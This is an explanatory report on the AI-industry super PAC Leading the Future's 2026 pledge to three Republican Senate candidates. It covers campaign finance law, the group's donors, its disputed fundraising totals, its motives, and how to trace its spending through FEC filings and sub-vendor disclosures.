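# Leading the Future's $2 million pledge to Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, 2026

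## What was pledged, who pledged it and under what rules

In late May 2026 Leading the Future, a political committee backed by investors and executives in artificial intelligence, announced that it would spend $2 million on three US Senate races. It supported the Republicans Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. President Donald Trump had endorsed all three, but none had yet won the party's nomination, which voters decide in primaries months before the November general election.

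Fox News (2026) first reported the pledge. Leading the Future told Fox that it would spend $1.5 million of the $2 million immediately, and that the money would pay for broadcast, cable and streaming advertisements, direct mail and text messages. A separate $750,000 would go to House primaries in California and Washington state. Fox News did not report how the $2 million would be divided among the three Senate races, so the group cannot be held to a sum for any one state. The report also gave no date for the remaining $500,000 and named no committee except Leading the Future, which does not itself buy advertisements.

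Leading the Future announced the pledge after May 16 and no later than May 26, 2026. Fox News wrote that Senator Bill Cassidy had lost Louisiana's Republican primary "last week", and a photo caption in the same story dates the eve of the primary to May 15, so the vote was on May 16. Miller (2026), in *Leading the Future*, described the pledge in an article dated May 26.

The Fox story misspells the names of Zac Moffatt, the group's co-strategist, and Alex Bores, a New York Democrat the group opposed. It also says Senator Steve Daines withdrew from the Montana race the previous year, but he withdrew in March 2026. Its fundraising figures have a larger problem, discussed below.

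### What a super PAC may and may not do

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. As News Times (2026) notes, super PACs owe this freedom to *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 case in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporations' spending on their own political messages. Later that year, a federal appeals court extended the reasoning to donations in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, ruling that the government may not cap what people give to groups that only spend independently.

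The reasoning also explains the ban on coordination. Congress may limit gifts to candidates because a gift can buy a favour. The Court held that money spent without the candidate's involvement carries no such danger, since it isn't part of a bargain. That argument fails once a super PAC plans its advertisements with a campaign, so the law treats the cost as a gift to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. Many people think the distinction is too weak to justify such different rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger and better enforced rules on independence, and ultimately for overturning the framework that permits unlimited spending.

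The spending is legally an independent expenditure, which is a payment for a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate and that the spender has not coordinated with a campaign or party committee. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which concerns how Leading the Future's affiliates report their vendors, sets out this statutory test. A television spot asking Louisianans to vote for Letlow meets the test, and the committee that pays for it must report it, but an advertisement that praises AI without naming a candidate would not qualify, even if it helps candidates who agree with it.

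Committees report to the FEC what they receive, spend and owe, but not what they intend to spend. Leading the Future could therefore spend only half of the $2 million it announced without breaking any rule. In this report, "pledged" means what the group announced, and "reported" means what appears in its FEC filings. An announcement can still be useful because a super PAC may not discuss its advertising plans directly with a campaign, but it may describe them to a news outlet, where the campaign can read about them.

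### The network and its donors

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025. It passes most of the money it raises to two other super PACs, American Mission, which spends on Republicans, and Think Big, which spends on Democrats. According to Campaign Legal Center, the two publish virtually identical mission statements. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists four transfers of $5 million before the pledge, one to each affiliate on December 15, 2025, and one to each on February 24, 2026. As of June 4, two days after Montana voted, Leading the Future had reported no independent expenditures of its own.

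Money for Letlow, Alme and Hern would therefore normally come from American Mission, which could afford it. According to Campaign Legal Center, by the end of April American Mission had received $10 million from Leading the Future and $250,000 from a company apparently controlled by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir. It had spent about $4.4 million, nearly all of it on independent expenditures, leaving close to $6 million. Leading the Future then sent each affiliate another $10 million between April and June, as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

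The network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that promotes the AI industry and does not have to name its donors. Another member, American Mission Florida, is a state committee that has supported Byron Donalds for governor, and it received $3 million from Leading the Future in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Neither has an evident role in the three Senate races, but the group includes both when it totals what "the network" has raised.

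Leading the Future has very few donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder, and Anna Brockman is his wife. The only other contributor is Perplexity, an AI search company. The amounts below come from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 and its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March 2026, the last it filed before the pledge.

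| Source of money | 2025 ($ million) | January to March 2026 ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, through a16z | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Ben Horowitz, through a16z | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Greg Brockman | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Anna Brockman | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Perplexity | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bank interest | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| **All receipts** | **50.31** | **25.23** | **75.54** |

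Four people supplied all but $100,000 of the contributions. The committee still held $51.1 million on March 31, so the Senate pledge equaled about 4% of its cash.

### Why the published totals disagree

Reported totals for Leading the Future's fundraising include $75 million, $100 million, $125 million and $140 million, sometimes for the same period. The filings support only the $75 million figure.

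The $100 million figure dates from the launch. Fortune (2025) described a "$100 million super PAC network" on August 26, 2025, when the committee had received $25.1 million, from a16z and Perplexity. The Brockmans' money arrived in September. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, still gave the $100 million figure in November 2026, citing WIRED.

Fox's story about the pledge reported that Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025 and had more than $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026. But the group reported to the FEC that it had raised $50.3 million and had $39.3 million in the bank. By April, Axios was reporting an announced total of more than $140 million for the group and its affiliates.

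Part of the gap must come from counting the whole network, including arms whose income does not pass through Leading the Future's account. NOTUS reported that in 2025 Leading the Future gave $5 million to each of the two super PACs and $5 million to the nonprofit Build American AI. That makes $15 million, but the committee reported only $11.0 million of outgoings for the year. If Build American AI received its $5 million, most or all of it came from somewhere else.

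The rest is probably money that donors have promised but not yet paid. Benzinga, summarising a CNBC report, said the group had raised $15 million in the first quarter of 2026, but the FEC report for that quarter shows $25 million from a16z alone. The announced figure may be lower because the group counts a promise when the donor makes it, while the FEC counts the money when it arrives. Some of February's $25 million would then have been in the 2025 total already. This is an inference, but it fits both numbers.

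Adding up the contributions listed in Campaign Legal Center's complaint also gives about $125 million ($125.1 million), but that total counts $50 million twice. The complaint lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and $50 million from their firm. In the FEC reports, these are the same $50 million. The firm made two payments of $25 million, and the committee attributed half of each payment to each founder, as the rules for partnerships require. Counting the firm's money once gives $75.1 million, which with interest equals the total in the table. The match between the complaint's sum and the group's own figure of $125 million does not confirm either one.

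The total has changed little in later reports. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), updated on August 24, still reported that the group had raised "more than $75 million". Axios reported that the group had $31.5 million in cash at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to affiliates, which implies that little new money came in during the spring. Stan reported that just over $20 million remained after the November election.

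### The policy the money is for

Leading the Future wants a national framework, a single set of federal AI rules that would replace differing state laws. Several states have passed AI laws, but Congress has not agreed on one. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-sponsored as a state legislator, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

The group argues that a company cannot sensibly build one product under fifty sets of rules, and that trying to do so would slow American firms while Chinese firms carry on. Announcing the Senate pledge, Moffatt spoke of "the importance of establishing a clear national framework", having told Fox News much the same in April about an earlier round of spending. In one advertisement against Bores, the network warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", KERA News reported. The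 Trump administration has also been pressing for a single federal framework.

Critics describe the same aim differently. Campaign Legal Center says the network's donors want candidates who will "keep AI largely unregulated". Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the industry's political money, told KERA News that much of the spending is about "sending a message to other candidates". Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, did the same by building up a very large fund, rewarding friends in both parties and making an example of opponents. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI groups modelled themselves on Fairshake. If the spending is meant to send a message, announcing it can influence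 candidates before anyone buys an advertisement.

These two descriptions are closer than they sound, since a national framework could be strict or nearly empty. The camps disagree mostly about whether state laws should give way before adequate federal ones exist. When Anthropic, the AI company behind the rival network Public First, gave $20 million to a nonprofit in that network, it described the recipient as opposing "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". By that description, the nonprofit objects to losing the state rules first, not to federal rules as such.

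In the summer of 2026, the federal rules were not imminent. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told KERA News that there was interest in national standards but "little energy being spent on actually writing those standards" before the midterms. A Senate candidate who endorsed a national framework that spring was endorsing the principle before its contents had been decided.

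### Where the three races stood

The pledge covered three contests at quite different stages. The group made it no later than May 26, a week before Montana's June 2 primary. Daines was retiring, and both he and Trump had endorsed Alme, a former US attorney, to succeed him. The group had said its advertising would ensure its candidates were "defined early", but by May 26 it was too late for that in Montana, and any money meant for the primary had to be spent within days.

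Oklahoma's primary followed on June 16, three weeks after the same date. Markwayne Mullin had held the seat until he left the Senate earlier in the year to become secretary of homeland security. His term was due to end in January 2027, so the winner in November would serve a full six-year term. Fox News incorrectly reported that the winner would serve the last two years of Mullin's term. Hern, a member of the House, was the frontrunner.

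Louisiana had already voted on May 16, when Cassidy, the sitting senator and a target of Trump's, came third. No candidate won a majority, so the top two went to a runoff on June 27. They were Letlow, a member of the House, and John Fleming, the state treasurer and a former congressman. Fox News called Letlow the favourite for both the nomination and the seat. Leading the Future had about a month left to spend there, more than in either of the other states, and its candidate's opponent was already known.

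## Why the group backed these three candidates

Leading the Future picked three likely winners. Letlow, Alme and Hern all had Trump's endorsement and were running in states that usually vote Republican, and none of the three still had to beat a sitting senator.

Trump endorsed Letlow in January 2026, before she declared her candidacy, PBS reported, and she led the first round of voting by about 17 points. Five Republican senators then backed her for the runoff, according to Semafor. Fox News called the other two candidates frontrunners but not Alme, though he was an obvious favourite because the president and the retiring senator backed him.

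Trump won Oklahoma by 34 points in 2024, Louisiana by 22 and Montana by 20. These margins are a rough guide to how safe the three Senate seats were for Republicans, as coverage of the pledge doesn't include forecasters' ratings. Montana's seat was probably the least safe. The state had a Democratic senator, Jon Tester, until January 2025, and by August Alme faced a well-organised independent, Seth Bodnar, as well as a Democrat and a Libertarian.

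The Senate picks were cautious compared with the risks the group had taken elsewhere. In April it pledged $1.5 million for three House primaries in which, Fox News wrote, outside money "could prove decisive", and one of its candidates, Jim Kingston of Georgia, did not yet have Trump's endorsement. It also spent more than $1 million to help a Democrat, Melissa Bean, win an Illinois primary. Sledge found that Leading the Future and its rival Public First together put $50.7 million into primaries, most of it where the outcome was in doubt. They spent $21.3 million of that for or against one candidate, Alex Bores.

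### What the candidates had said and done about AI

Fox News quoted none of the three on AI when it reported the pledge, and their public records on the subject are thin.

Letlow and Hern had each cast one relevant vote, for the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed it in May 2025 with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Their votes are weak evidence of what they think about AI, because the clause was a tiny part of the bill and only two House Republicans voted no.

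Letlow has no known AI bill. Her clearest statement, made after the runoff, concerns a data center. In her office's *Letlow Statement on Meta Expansion in Northeast Louisiana*, dated July 13, 2026, she welcomed Meta's "transformative, $50 billion expansion" in Richland Parish. She was pleased that the company had promised to cover the full cost, which would protect people's electricity bills, and she hoped the project would give the area's children a reason to stay. She did not mention rules for AI.

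Hern has talked about AI in similarly general terms. He told Bartlesville Radio that AI would keep raising productivity and that the country needs technological progress to stay competitive. He also acknowledged worries about privacy and government surveillance. No AI bill of his has turned up either, though one may exist.

Alme has never served in Congress, so he has no voting record there. His fullest remarks came three months after the pledge, in KTVH's *Montana U.S. Senate candidates discuss how to manage data centers, AI* (2026). On August 31 Trump had written that communities refusing data centers would "end up being backwards and poor". Alme said he understood the president's interest in economic development but thought local communities should decide. He wanted companies to be open about their electricity and water use and to hire locally, and he expected data centers to bring tax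 revenue and well-paid jobs.

Alme said the federal government would need to consider regulating AI because the issue affects every state. That is close to Leading the Future's position, but he did not say whether federal rules should replace state ones, which is the disputed point. His view that towns should decide on data centers is less favorable to the industry, because towns could reject them. Still, his main opponents wanted stricter measures. Bodnar wanted independent reviews of major AI models, and the Democrat, Alani Bankhead, wanted a moratorium on large data centers.

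Other Republicans whom the group supported in May had done far more on AI than the three Senate candidates. Michael Baumgartner of Washington state had written a bill to impose a five-year moratorium on new state and local AI mandates while keeping basic consumer protection laws, according to the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025). Jay Obernolte of California was working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a federal AI framework, and they published a draft on June 4, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

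### The group's stated reasons

On May 22, 2026, Leading the Future endorsed ten House Republicans, including Baumgartner, Letlow and Hern. Alme, who was not in the House, could not be on that list. The endorsements show that the group supported Letlow and Hern, who were both running for the Senate, as part of a wider effort to gain allies among House Republicans.

Moffatt told Fox News that the group wanted to "cultivate a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress" who saw AI's economic benefits and the need for a national framework. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson, also used the phrase "deep bench" when Axios asked about the group's money in July. Leading the Future used a stronger phrase, "proven legislative champions", to explain its support for Obernolte. The stronger wording fits his record, since he had already acted for the group's cause, which the Senate candidates might do later.

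Moffatt's test excludes very few Republicans. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that overriding state AI laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future did not name any bill that Letlow, Alme or Hern had agreed to support.

If the candidates' records on AI do not explain why the group backed them, their chances of winning might. Backing people who are likely to win anyway can still make sense for a lobby, and it might have made sense here for three reasons.

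### Votes in the Senate

A national framework must pass the Senate, where the ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from Trump's bill. Cassidy, Daines and Mullin, who then held the three seats, all voted with the majority. The count exaggerates the opposition, because even supporters of the ban voted to drop it after a compromise collapsed. But the vote shows why an industry that wants to override state laws would look for new supporters in the Senate, and why it would need more than three.

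Senators also serve long terms, so one who wins in 2026 will hold the seat until January 2033 and will probably vote on several AI bills. Split evenly, the pledge came to about $670,000 per candidate. CNBC put the group's spending against Bores, a House candidate, at about $8 million. Even if a modest sum has no effect on the election, it may be worth spending if it makes a future senator more willing to return the group's calls.

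The November results made that access less valuable. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, helped by voters' anger over data centers. Republican senators in the minority chair no committees and cannot decide which bills come to the floor. They still have some leverage, since most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and a Democratic AI bill would need Republican support.

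### Goodwill with the president

Leading the Future had annoyed the White House from the start. In October 2025 NBC News' *'Slap in the face'* reported that the group had not consulted the administration before launching, and that officials objected to its plan to support Democrats as well as Republicans. They also disliked Josh Vlasto, its other leader, who had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. One official warned donors to "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". The threat mattered because those donors' companies had much to gain or lose from federal AI policy, and Marc Andreessen was a close adviser to the president.

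By February 2026 the group's relations with the White House may have improved. NBC News wrote that the White House had "initially" been unhappy, in a report on the group's plan to spend $5 million on Byron Donalds, Trump's choice for governor of Florida. But in March Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, started a competing group, the Innovation Council. It would spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026).

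David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, welcomed the new organisation. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of the organisation spending anything on federal elections, and the organisation's YouTube video had 15 views. Leading the Future, which had money and was already buying advertisements, therefore had a chance to become the AI group that helped Trump's candidates.

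It is unclear whether Leading the Future chose the three to ease its quarrel with the White House. Nobody at the group has said so, and the same choices would have made sense without the quarrel. Trump's endorsement greatly helps a candidate become the frontrunner in a Republican primary, so a group that wants to back frontrunners will mostly back his candidates. The pledge also didn't address the White House's main complaint, since Leading the Future kept giving as much to its Democratic affiliate as to its Republican one.

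### Fairshake and the value of a winning record

Backing favourites also gives a group a good record to advertise. CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries. Two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., an Illinois Democrat, had lost. The group was already citing its victories in April, when Moffatt said "our recent success across other primaries" had allowed it to expand.

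A record of backing likely winners is weak evidence of a group's power. If three candidates each have a 90% chance of winning without the group's help, and their chances are independent, all three will win about 73% of the time even if the group spends nothing. Its money can rarely change a result, because each candidate would lose only one race in ten without it.

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a crypto industry group that Vlasto advised in 2024. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 91% of its races that year and offered this as proof of what voters wanted, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). White says Fairshake spread fairly small sums across races that its candidates were always going to win, which rewards friends and raises the win rate.

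Fairshake had also given politicians reason to fear it. In 2024 it spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and took credit when he lost. Estimates of its total spending that year range from $130 million (NBC News) to $200 million (CNBC). Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The law gave the crypto industry much of what it had paid for, but Trump also wanted it, so CNBC goes too far in presenting it as a result of the spending.

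A Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White, whose count differs slightly, found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million the network spent went to candidates who lost. Brown won back a Senate seat after the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him. White concludes that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the crypto groups, although the overall win rate was as high as before.

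This suggests that Fairshake's easy wins were not the main source of its influence. A member of Congress who expects to win comfortably has little to fear from a group that only backs favourites. Leading the Future's nearest equivalent to the 2024 campaign against Brown was its effort to defeat Bores, who lost his primary. The Senate pledge was the other half of the model, a reward for politicians who seemed friendly. It might encourage others to be friendly too, but only if they believed the group could also hurt them.

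The losses in competitive races are also the best argument for caution. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. A donor who saw those figures might well prefer to spend $2 million on three favourites, even knowing that most of them would have won without it.

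### How much loyalty the money buys

A candidate who was going to win anyway has less reason to be grateful to a backer, and even less if he has several. Defending Our Values, a super PAC in the rival network that favours more AI safeguards, reported spending more on Hern than American Mission did, according to Transformer. If Hern felt grateful to both, his loyalties would conflict on any bill for AI safeguards that the industry opposed.

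Donalds shows how a politician can accept the industry's support without committing to its policies. Leading the Future's affiliate was advertising for him in Florida, and Hunt praised his understanding of the state's future. But Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026) reports that he had also supported Governor Ron DeSantis's view that states must protect children from harms linked to AI. The affiliate's advertisements promoted Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI. That was probably sensible, given how unpopular the industry had become, but a candidate who wins this way has promised voters nothing about AI and has more reason to thank Trump than the group that paid for the advertisements.

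## How to trace the money in federal filings

Leading the Future's motives are partly guesswork, but anyone can check its spending on Letlow, Alme and Hern on the FEC's website. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the committee that pays for the advertisements.
2. Collect its 24-hour and 48-hour reports, in which it tells the FEC about an independent expenditure within a day or two of the advertisement appearing.
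3. Pick out the payments for the right candidate, state and election.
4. Discard any version of a report that the committee has since corrected.
5. Compare the result with the committee's monthly reports.

### Finding the right committee

Leading the Future leaves the advertising to its affiliates, so the committee to search for is American Mission, FEC number C00916692. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* (2026), part of Molly White's tracker, lists it as the spender for both Letlow and Hern. Searching by number is safer because the name is easy to confuse with American Mission Florida.

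Another committee to check for the general election is Building the Future (C00960328), which supports candidates who favour data centers. It began running advertisements in mid-October, according to Citation Needed. That was too late to affect any of the three nominations.

Searching by candidate instead of committee also returns spending by other groups. On June 11 an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), put the AI groups' combined support for Hern at $1.03 million. Most of that came from Defending Our Values, which belongs to the rival network and had no part in the pledge.

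The FEC's search page for independent expenditures has filters that show only 24-hour and 48-hour reports, and only the latest version of each. Campaign Legal Center used both filters when it added up American Mission's spending for its complaint.

### When each report is due

Under FEC regulations (2023), a committee must file a 48-hour report once its independent expenditures on an election reach $10,000 in a calendar year, and another for each additional $10,000. The FEC must receive each report by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the second day after the reported advertisement first reaches the public, regardless of when the committee paid for it.

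From the 19th day through the second day before the election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the committee must report by the end of the next day. If an advertisement first runs on the day before the election or on election day, the committee only has to include it in its next regular report.

The dates below come from the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*.

| Election | Date | Last day of 48-hour reporting | 24-hour reporting |
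|---|---|---|---|
| Montana primary | June 2 | May 13 | May 14 to May 31 |
| Oklahoma primary | June 16 | May 27 | May 28 to June 14 |
| Louisiana Senate runoff | June 27 | June 7 | June 8 to June 25 |

Montana was already in its 24-hour reporting period when Leading the Future announced the pledge. If American Mission had spent $1,000 or more on new advertisements for Alme between then and May 31, the FEC should have received a report by the following night.

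American Mission also files monthly reports, which must list all its independent expenditures again. According to the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports*, the report for May was due on June 20 and the report for June on July 20. In the autumn, two special reports replace the usual ones. The first covers activity through October 14 and was due on October 22, and the second covers activity through November 23 and was due on December 3.

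The monthly reports repeat what the faster ones contain, so adding the two together counts the same money twice. They also include last-minute advertisements and sums below the thresholds, which the faster reports can omit. The monthly reports are useful as a check, because if any other payment appears in only one set of reports, one of them probably needs correcting.

### The June 10 filing, line by line

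American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, shows how the procedure works. Its two pages list four payments, all to Summit Ridge Media Group.

| Date paid or owed | Purpose | Candidate and election | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Media placement, text messages | Kevin Hern, Oklahoma primary | $101,980.44 |
| June 8 | Media placement, media production | Kevin Hern, Oklahoma primary | $118,636.11 |
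| June 8 | Media placement, text messages | Barry Moore, Alabama runoff | $320,584.69 |
| June 5 | Media production | Barry Moore, Alabama runoff | $9,500.00 |
| | | **Report total** | **$550,701.24** |

The first two lines add up to $220,616.55, the amount for Hern. The other $330,084.69 supported Moore, a congressman running for the Senate in Alabama, who was not part of the pledge. Because both men were Republicans seeking Senate seats and both payments went to the same company, a reader could easily mistake the total for money spent on the pledged races, which would make the support for Hern look two and a half times as large as it was.

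All four lines give June 9 as the day the messages reached the public. Both elections were on June 16, so the 24-hour rule applied and the report was due by the end of June 10. American Mission filed it at 7:55 that evening.

Each line also shows a running total of what the committee has spent on that election during the year. For Oklahoma, that total is $220,616.55, the sum of the two payments. American Mission had therefore reported no earlier spending for or against anyone in the Oklahoma Senate primary.

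The same running total appears beside both of Hern's payments, so anyone who added the totals instead of the payments would get $441,233.10. The gap between a payment and the running total can be even larger. In an April 3 report on a House race in Georgia, American Mission listed one payment of $250,000 for Clay Fuller beside a running total of $686,580, most of which it had spent in March.

The stated purposes are vague because "media placement" could mean television, streaming or other online advertising, and American Mission combined it with text messages or production costs in three of the four lines. The June 10 filing confirms only one of the methods Leading the Future had promised, text messages for Hern, and lists no mail.

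### Matching the election and removing duplicates

A candidate can receive support in more than one election in the same year. Citation Needed lists a further $252,901 from American Mission for Hern on July 2, which the committee assigned to the general election. Transformer correctly gives his total from American Mission as $473,518, which combines the June and July money. Using that total for the primary alone would more than double what American Mission reported spending before the primary.

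Committees also correct their reports. In March, Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC in the rival network, withdrew about $1 million of reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr. by changing every line to zero, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Anyone still using the original report would count $1 million that the committee no longer said it had spent. When a correction changes an amount only slightly, it is easy to count both versions by mistake. Each payment has a transaction number, such as SE24.32244 for Hern's first one, that helps identify the same payment in two reports.

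Trackers automate much of this work. Transformer's software collects new filings every six hours and replaces old versions with corrected ones, according to *About This Tracker*. A figure copied from a tracker needs a date because totals can change. In mid-June, Transformer showed $467,138 from American Mission for Letlow, and Citation Needed later showed $1.2 million.

Trackers can also be wrong. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* gives July 14 as the date of the Alabama runoff, but Moore won it on June 16, as News From The States reported. The same tracker lists $286,000 from American Mission in support of Alme in an entry dated June 19, more than two weeks after Montana's primary. A Citation Needed page updated after the primary, though perhaps before June 19, showed no spending by AI committees in that race. Finding the filing behind the entry can settle such a conflict.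 If the $286,000 is genuine, it belongs to the general election and cannot have helped Alme win the nomination.

### What the filings leave out

A committee can book advertising weeks ahead without telling the FEC, because the reporting period starts only when the advertising reaches the public. On July 16, American Mission committed $48,951.63 to text messages supporting Harriet Hageman in Wyoming. The messages went out on July 23, and the committee reported them on July 25, the last day allowed and nine days after it made the commitment. Once the first message in a race appears, the committee must count its signed contracts for that election towards the reporting threshold. Until then, a lack of filings does not prove that a group has broken its promise to spend. Television stations must keep public records of political bookings, which may show a reservation sooner.

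By election day this gap has mostly closed, since any advertisement meant to influence the vote has already run. The other omissions last longer.

Issue advertisements, which stop short of asking for a vote, may be hard to trace to a candidate. If American Mission paid for a message that only thanked Hern for supporting innovation, the cost would still appear in a monthly report, but perhaps as ordinary spending with no candidate's name attached. American Mission could have spent little this way before the pledge, since its operating costs came to only $243,185 in the figures Campaign Legal Center compiled at the end of April.

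Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, is harder to follow because it does not file a political committee's regular reports. It would have to tell the FEC if it openly urged people to vote for Letlow, and file a notice within 24 hours if it ran a television or radio advertisement that named a candidate shortly before an election. The FEC's *Electioneering communications periods* lists the dates when the 24-hour rule applies, roughly the last month before a primary or runoff. The notice is a separate form, so a search for independent expenditures will miss it. The rule doesn't cover mail, text messages or most online advertising, so the nonprofit could pay for any of these without reporting an amount, as long as the wording didn't ask for a vote.

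In May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and said it would support them with "paid awareness campaigns" through the nonprofit Build American AI, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which found no figures for the spending. Nothing links the nonprofit to advertising for Letlow, Alme or Hern, but the total in the FEC's records is still only a minimum for the network's spending on them.

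### Summit Ridge Media Group

The filings also leave out the firms that made the advertisements, bought the airtime and sent the texts. American Mission reports only its payments to Summit Ridge. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about this on May 5, 2026, before the pledge.

Summit Ridge's owners, whom the complaint does not identify, registered the company in Delaware on October 30, 2025, two months after American Mission was formed. American Mission began paying it in December. The company's address in the filings, on Mae Anne Avenue in Reno, Nevada, belongs to the Ridgeview Mail Center. Campaign Legal Center found no website for the company and no clients except American Mission and its Florida namesake. Yet American Mission reported paying it for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and even bank fees.

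Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, had the same arrangement with Lantern Production Consultants. Lantern was registered in Delaware on the same day as Summit Ridge, and its address is also a mail center in Nevada. By the end of April, the two super PACs had paid the two companies more than $10.5 million.

The complaint gives two figures for what American Mission paid Summit Ridge, $4,152,882 and $4,123,003, and describes each as 94.4% of the committee's spending. American Mission had spent $4,366,188 in all, so only the smaller figure matches that percentage. According to an appendix, the smaller figure covers independent expenditures, and the larger one adds $29,879 of overheads, which brings Summit Ridge's share to 95.1%.

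Even the smaller figure may be slightly too high. The appendix lists $68,946 on March 4 for placing and producing advertisements, and $60,421 on the same day for placement alone. The difference is $8,525, exactly what American Mission had paid for production in December, so the $60,421 may already be included in the larger payment. Removing it would leave Summit Ridge's share almost unchanged.

None of this casts doubt on the amounts for Hern or Letlow, because a committee that pays through an intermediary must still report the right sum for the right candidate. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the $220,616.55 went to airtime and how much Summit Ridge kept. They also cannot check whether a firm working for American Mission worked for Hern's campaign too, which matters since a super PAC and a campaign can coordinate illegally through a shared firm.

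### The law on sub-vendors

A sub-vendor is a firm that does the work but receives its money through another company. Committees don't normally have to name sub-vendors. A campaign that hires an advertising agency reports its payments to the agency but doesn't have to list the television stations the agency pays. The FEC approved this in 1983, in an advisory opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign.

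The opinion relied on three facts about Mondale's agency: it was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, it had negotiated its contract with the campaign at arm's length, and it did not have to work full-time for the campaign and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center treats these facts as a test and argues that Summit Ridge fails every part.

Campaign Legal Center's evidence is strongest on the last part, because Summit Ridge's only known customers belonged to the same network. The group found no sign that Summit Ridge was looking for others, and the company didn't advertise or publish contact details. That weakens one answer American Mission could give, that a six-month-old company had not had time to find other customers.

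The evidence of shared staff and a lack of real negotiation is circumstantial. Campaign Legal Center acknowledges that public records do not show whether Summit Ridge has any officers or employees. It infers mainly from the timing and the close resemblance to Lantern that people linked to Leading the Future set the company up. It also argues that two organisations so dependent on each other could not have bargained as independent businesses. That is plausible, but confirming it would require the contract or the company's records.

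The FEC had better evidence in the earlier cases that the complaint cites. Steve Stockman's congressional campaign paid a company that one of its officials had helped start and that worked from the campaign's headquarters. Woody Jenkins, who ran for the Senate in Louisiana in 1996, admitted routing payments through his media firm to hide his use of a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting company, whose head held a post in the campaign, to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. All three cases ended in settlements. No comparable admission or shared official has come to light at Summit Ridge, although at this stage the FEC needs only enough evidence to justify an investigation.

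Some FEC commissioners have read the law more narrowly. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) describes an earlier case the group brought against Donald Trump's 2020 campaign and allied committees. The group alleged that they had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars in payments behind two firms, one of them American Made Media Consultants, which campaign officials had apparently created. Three commissioners, Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and Trey Trainor, voted to dismiss the case. They argued that a committee must name a sub-vendor only when the company it pays is "merely a conduit" for money meant for someone else. They also thought the rules were uncertain, and pointed out that Campaign Legal Center had asked the FEC to rewrite them.

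The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, so three votes against are enough to stop a case. Campaign Legal Center, which says the commissioners misread the law, sued over the dismissal. That lawsuit was still in progress when the group filed the complaint about American Mission.

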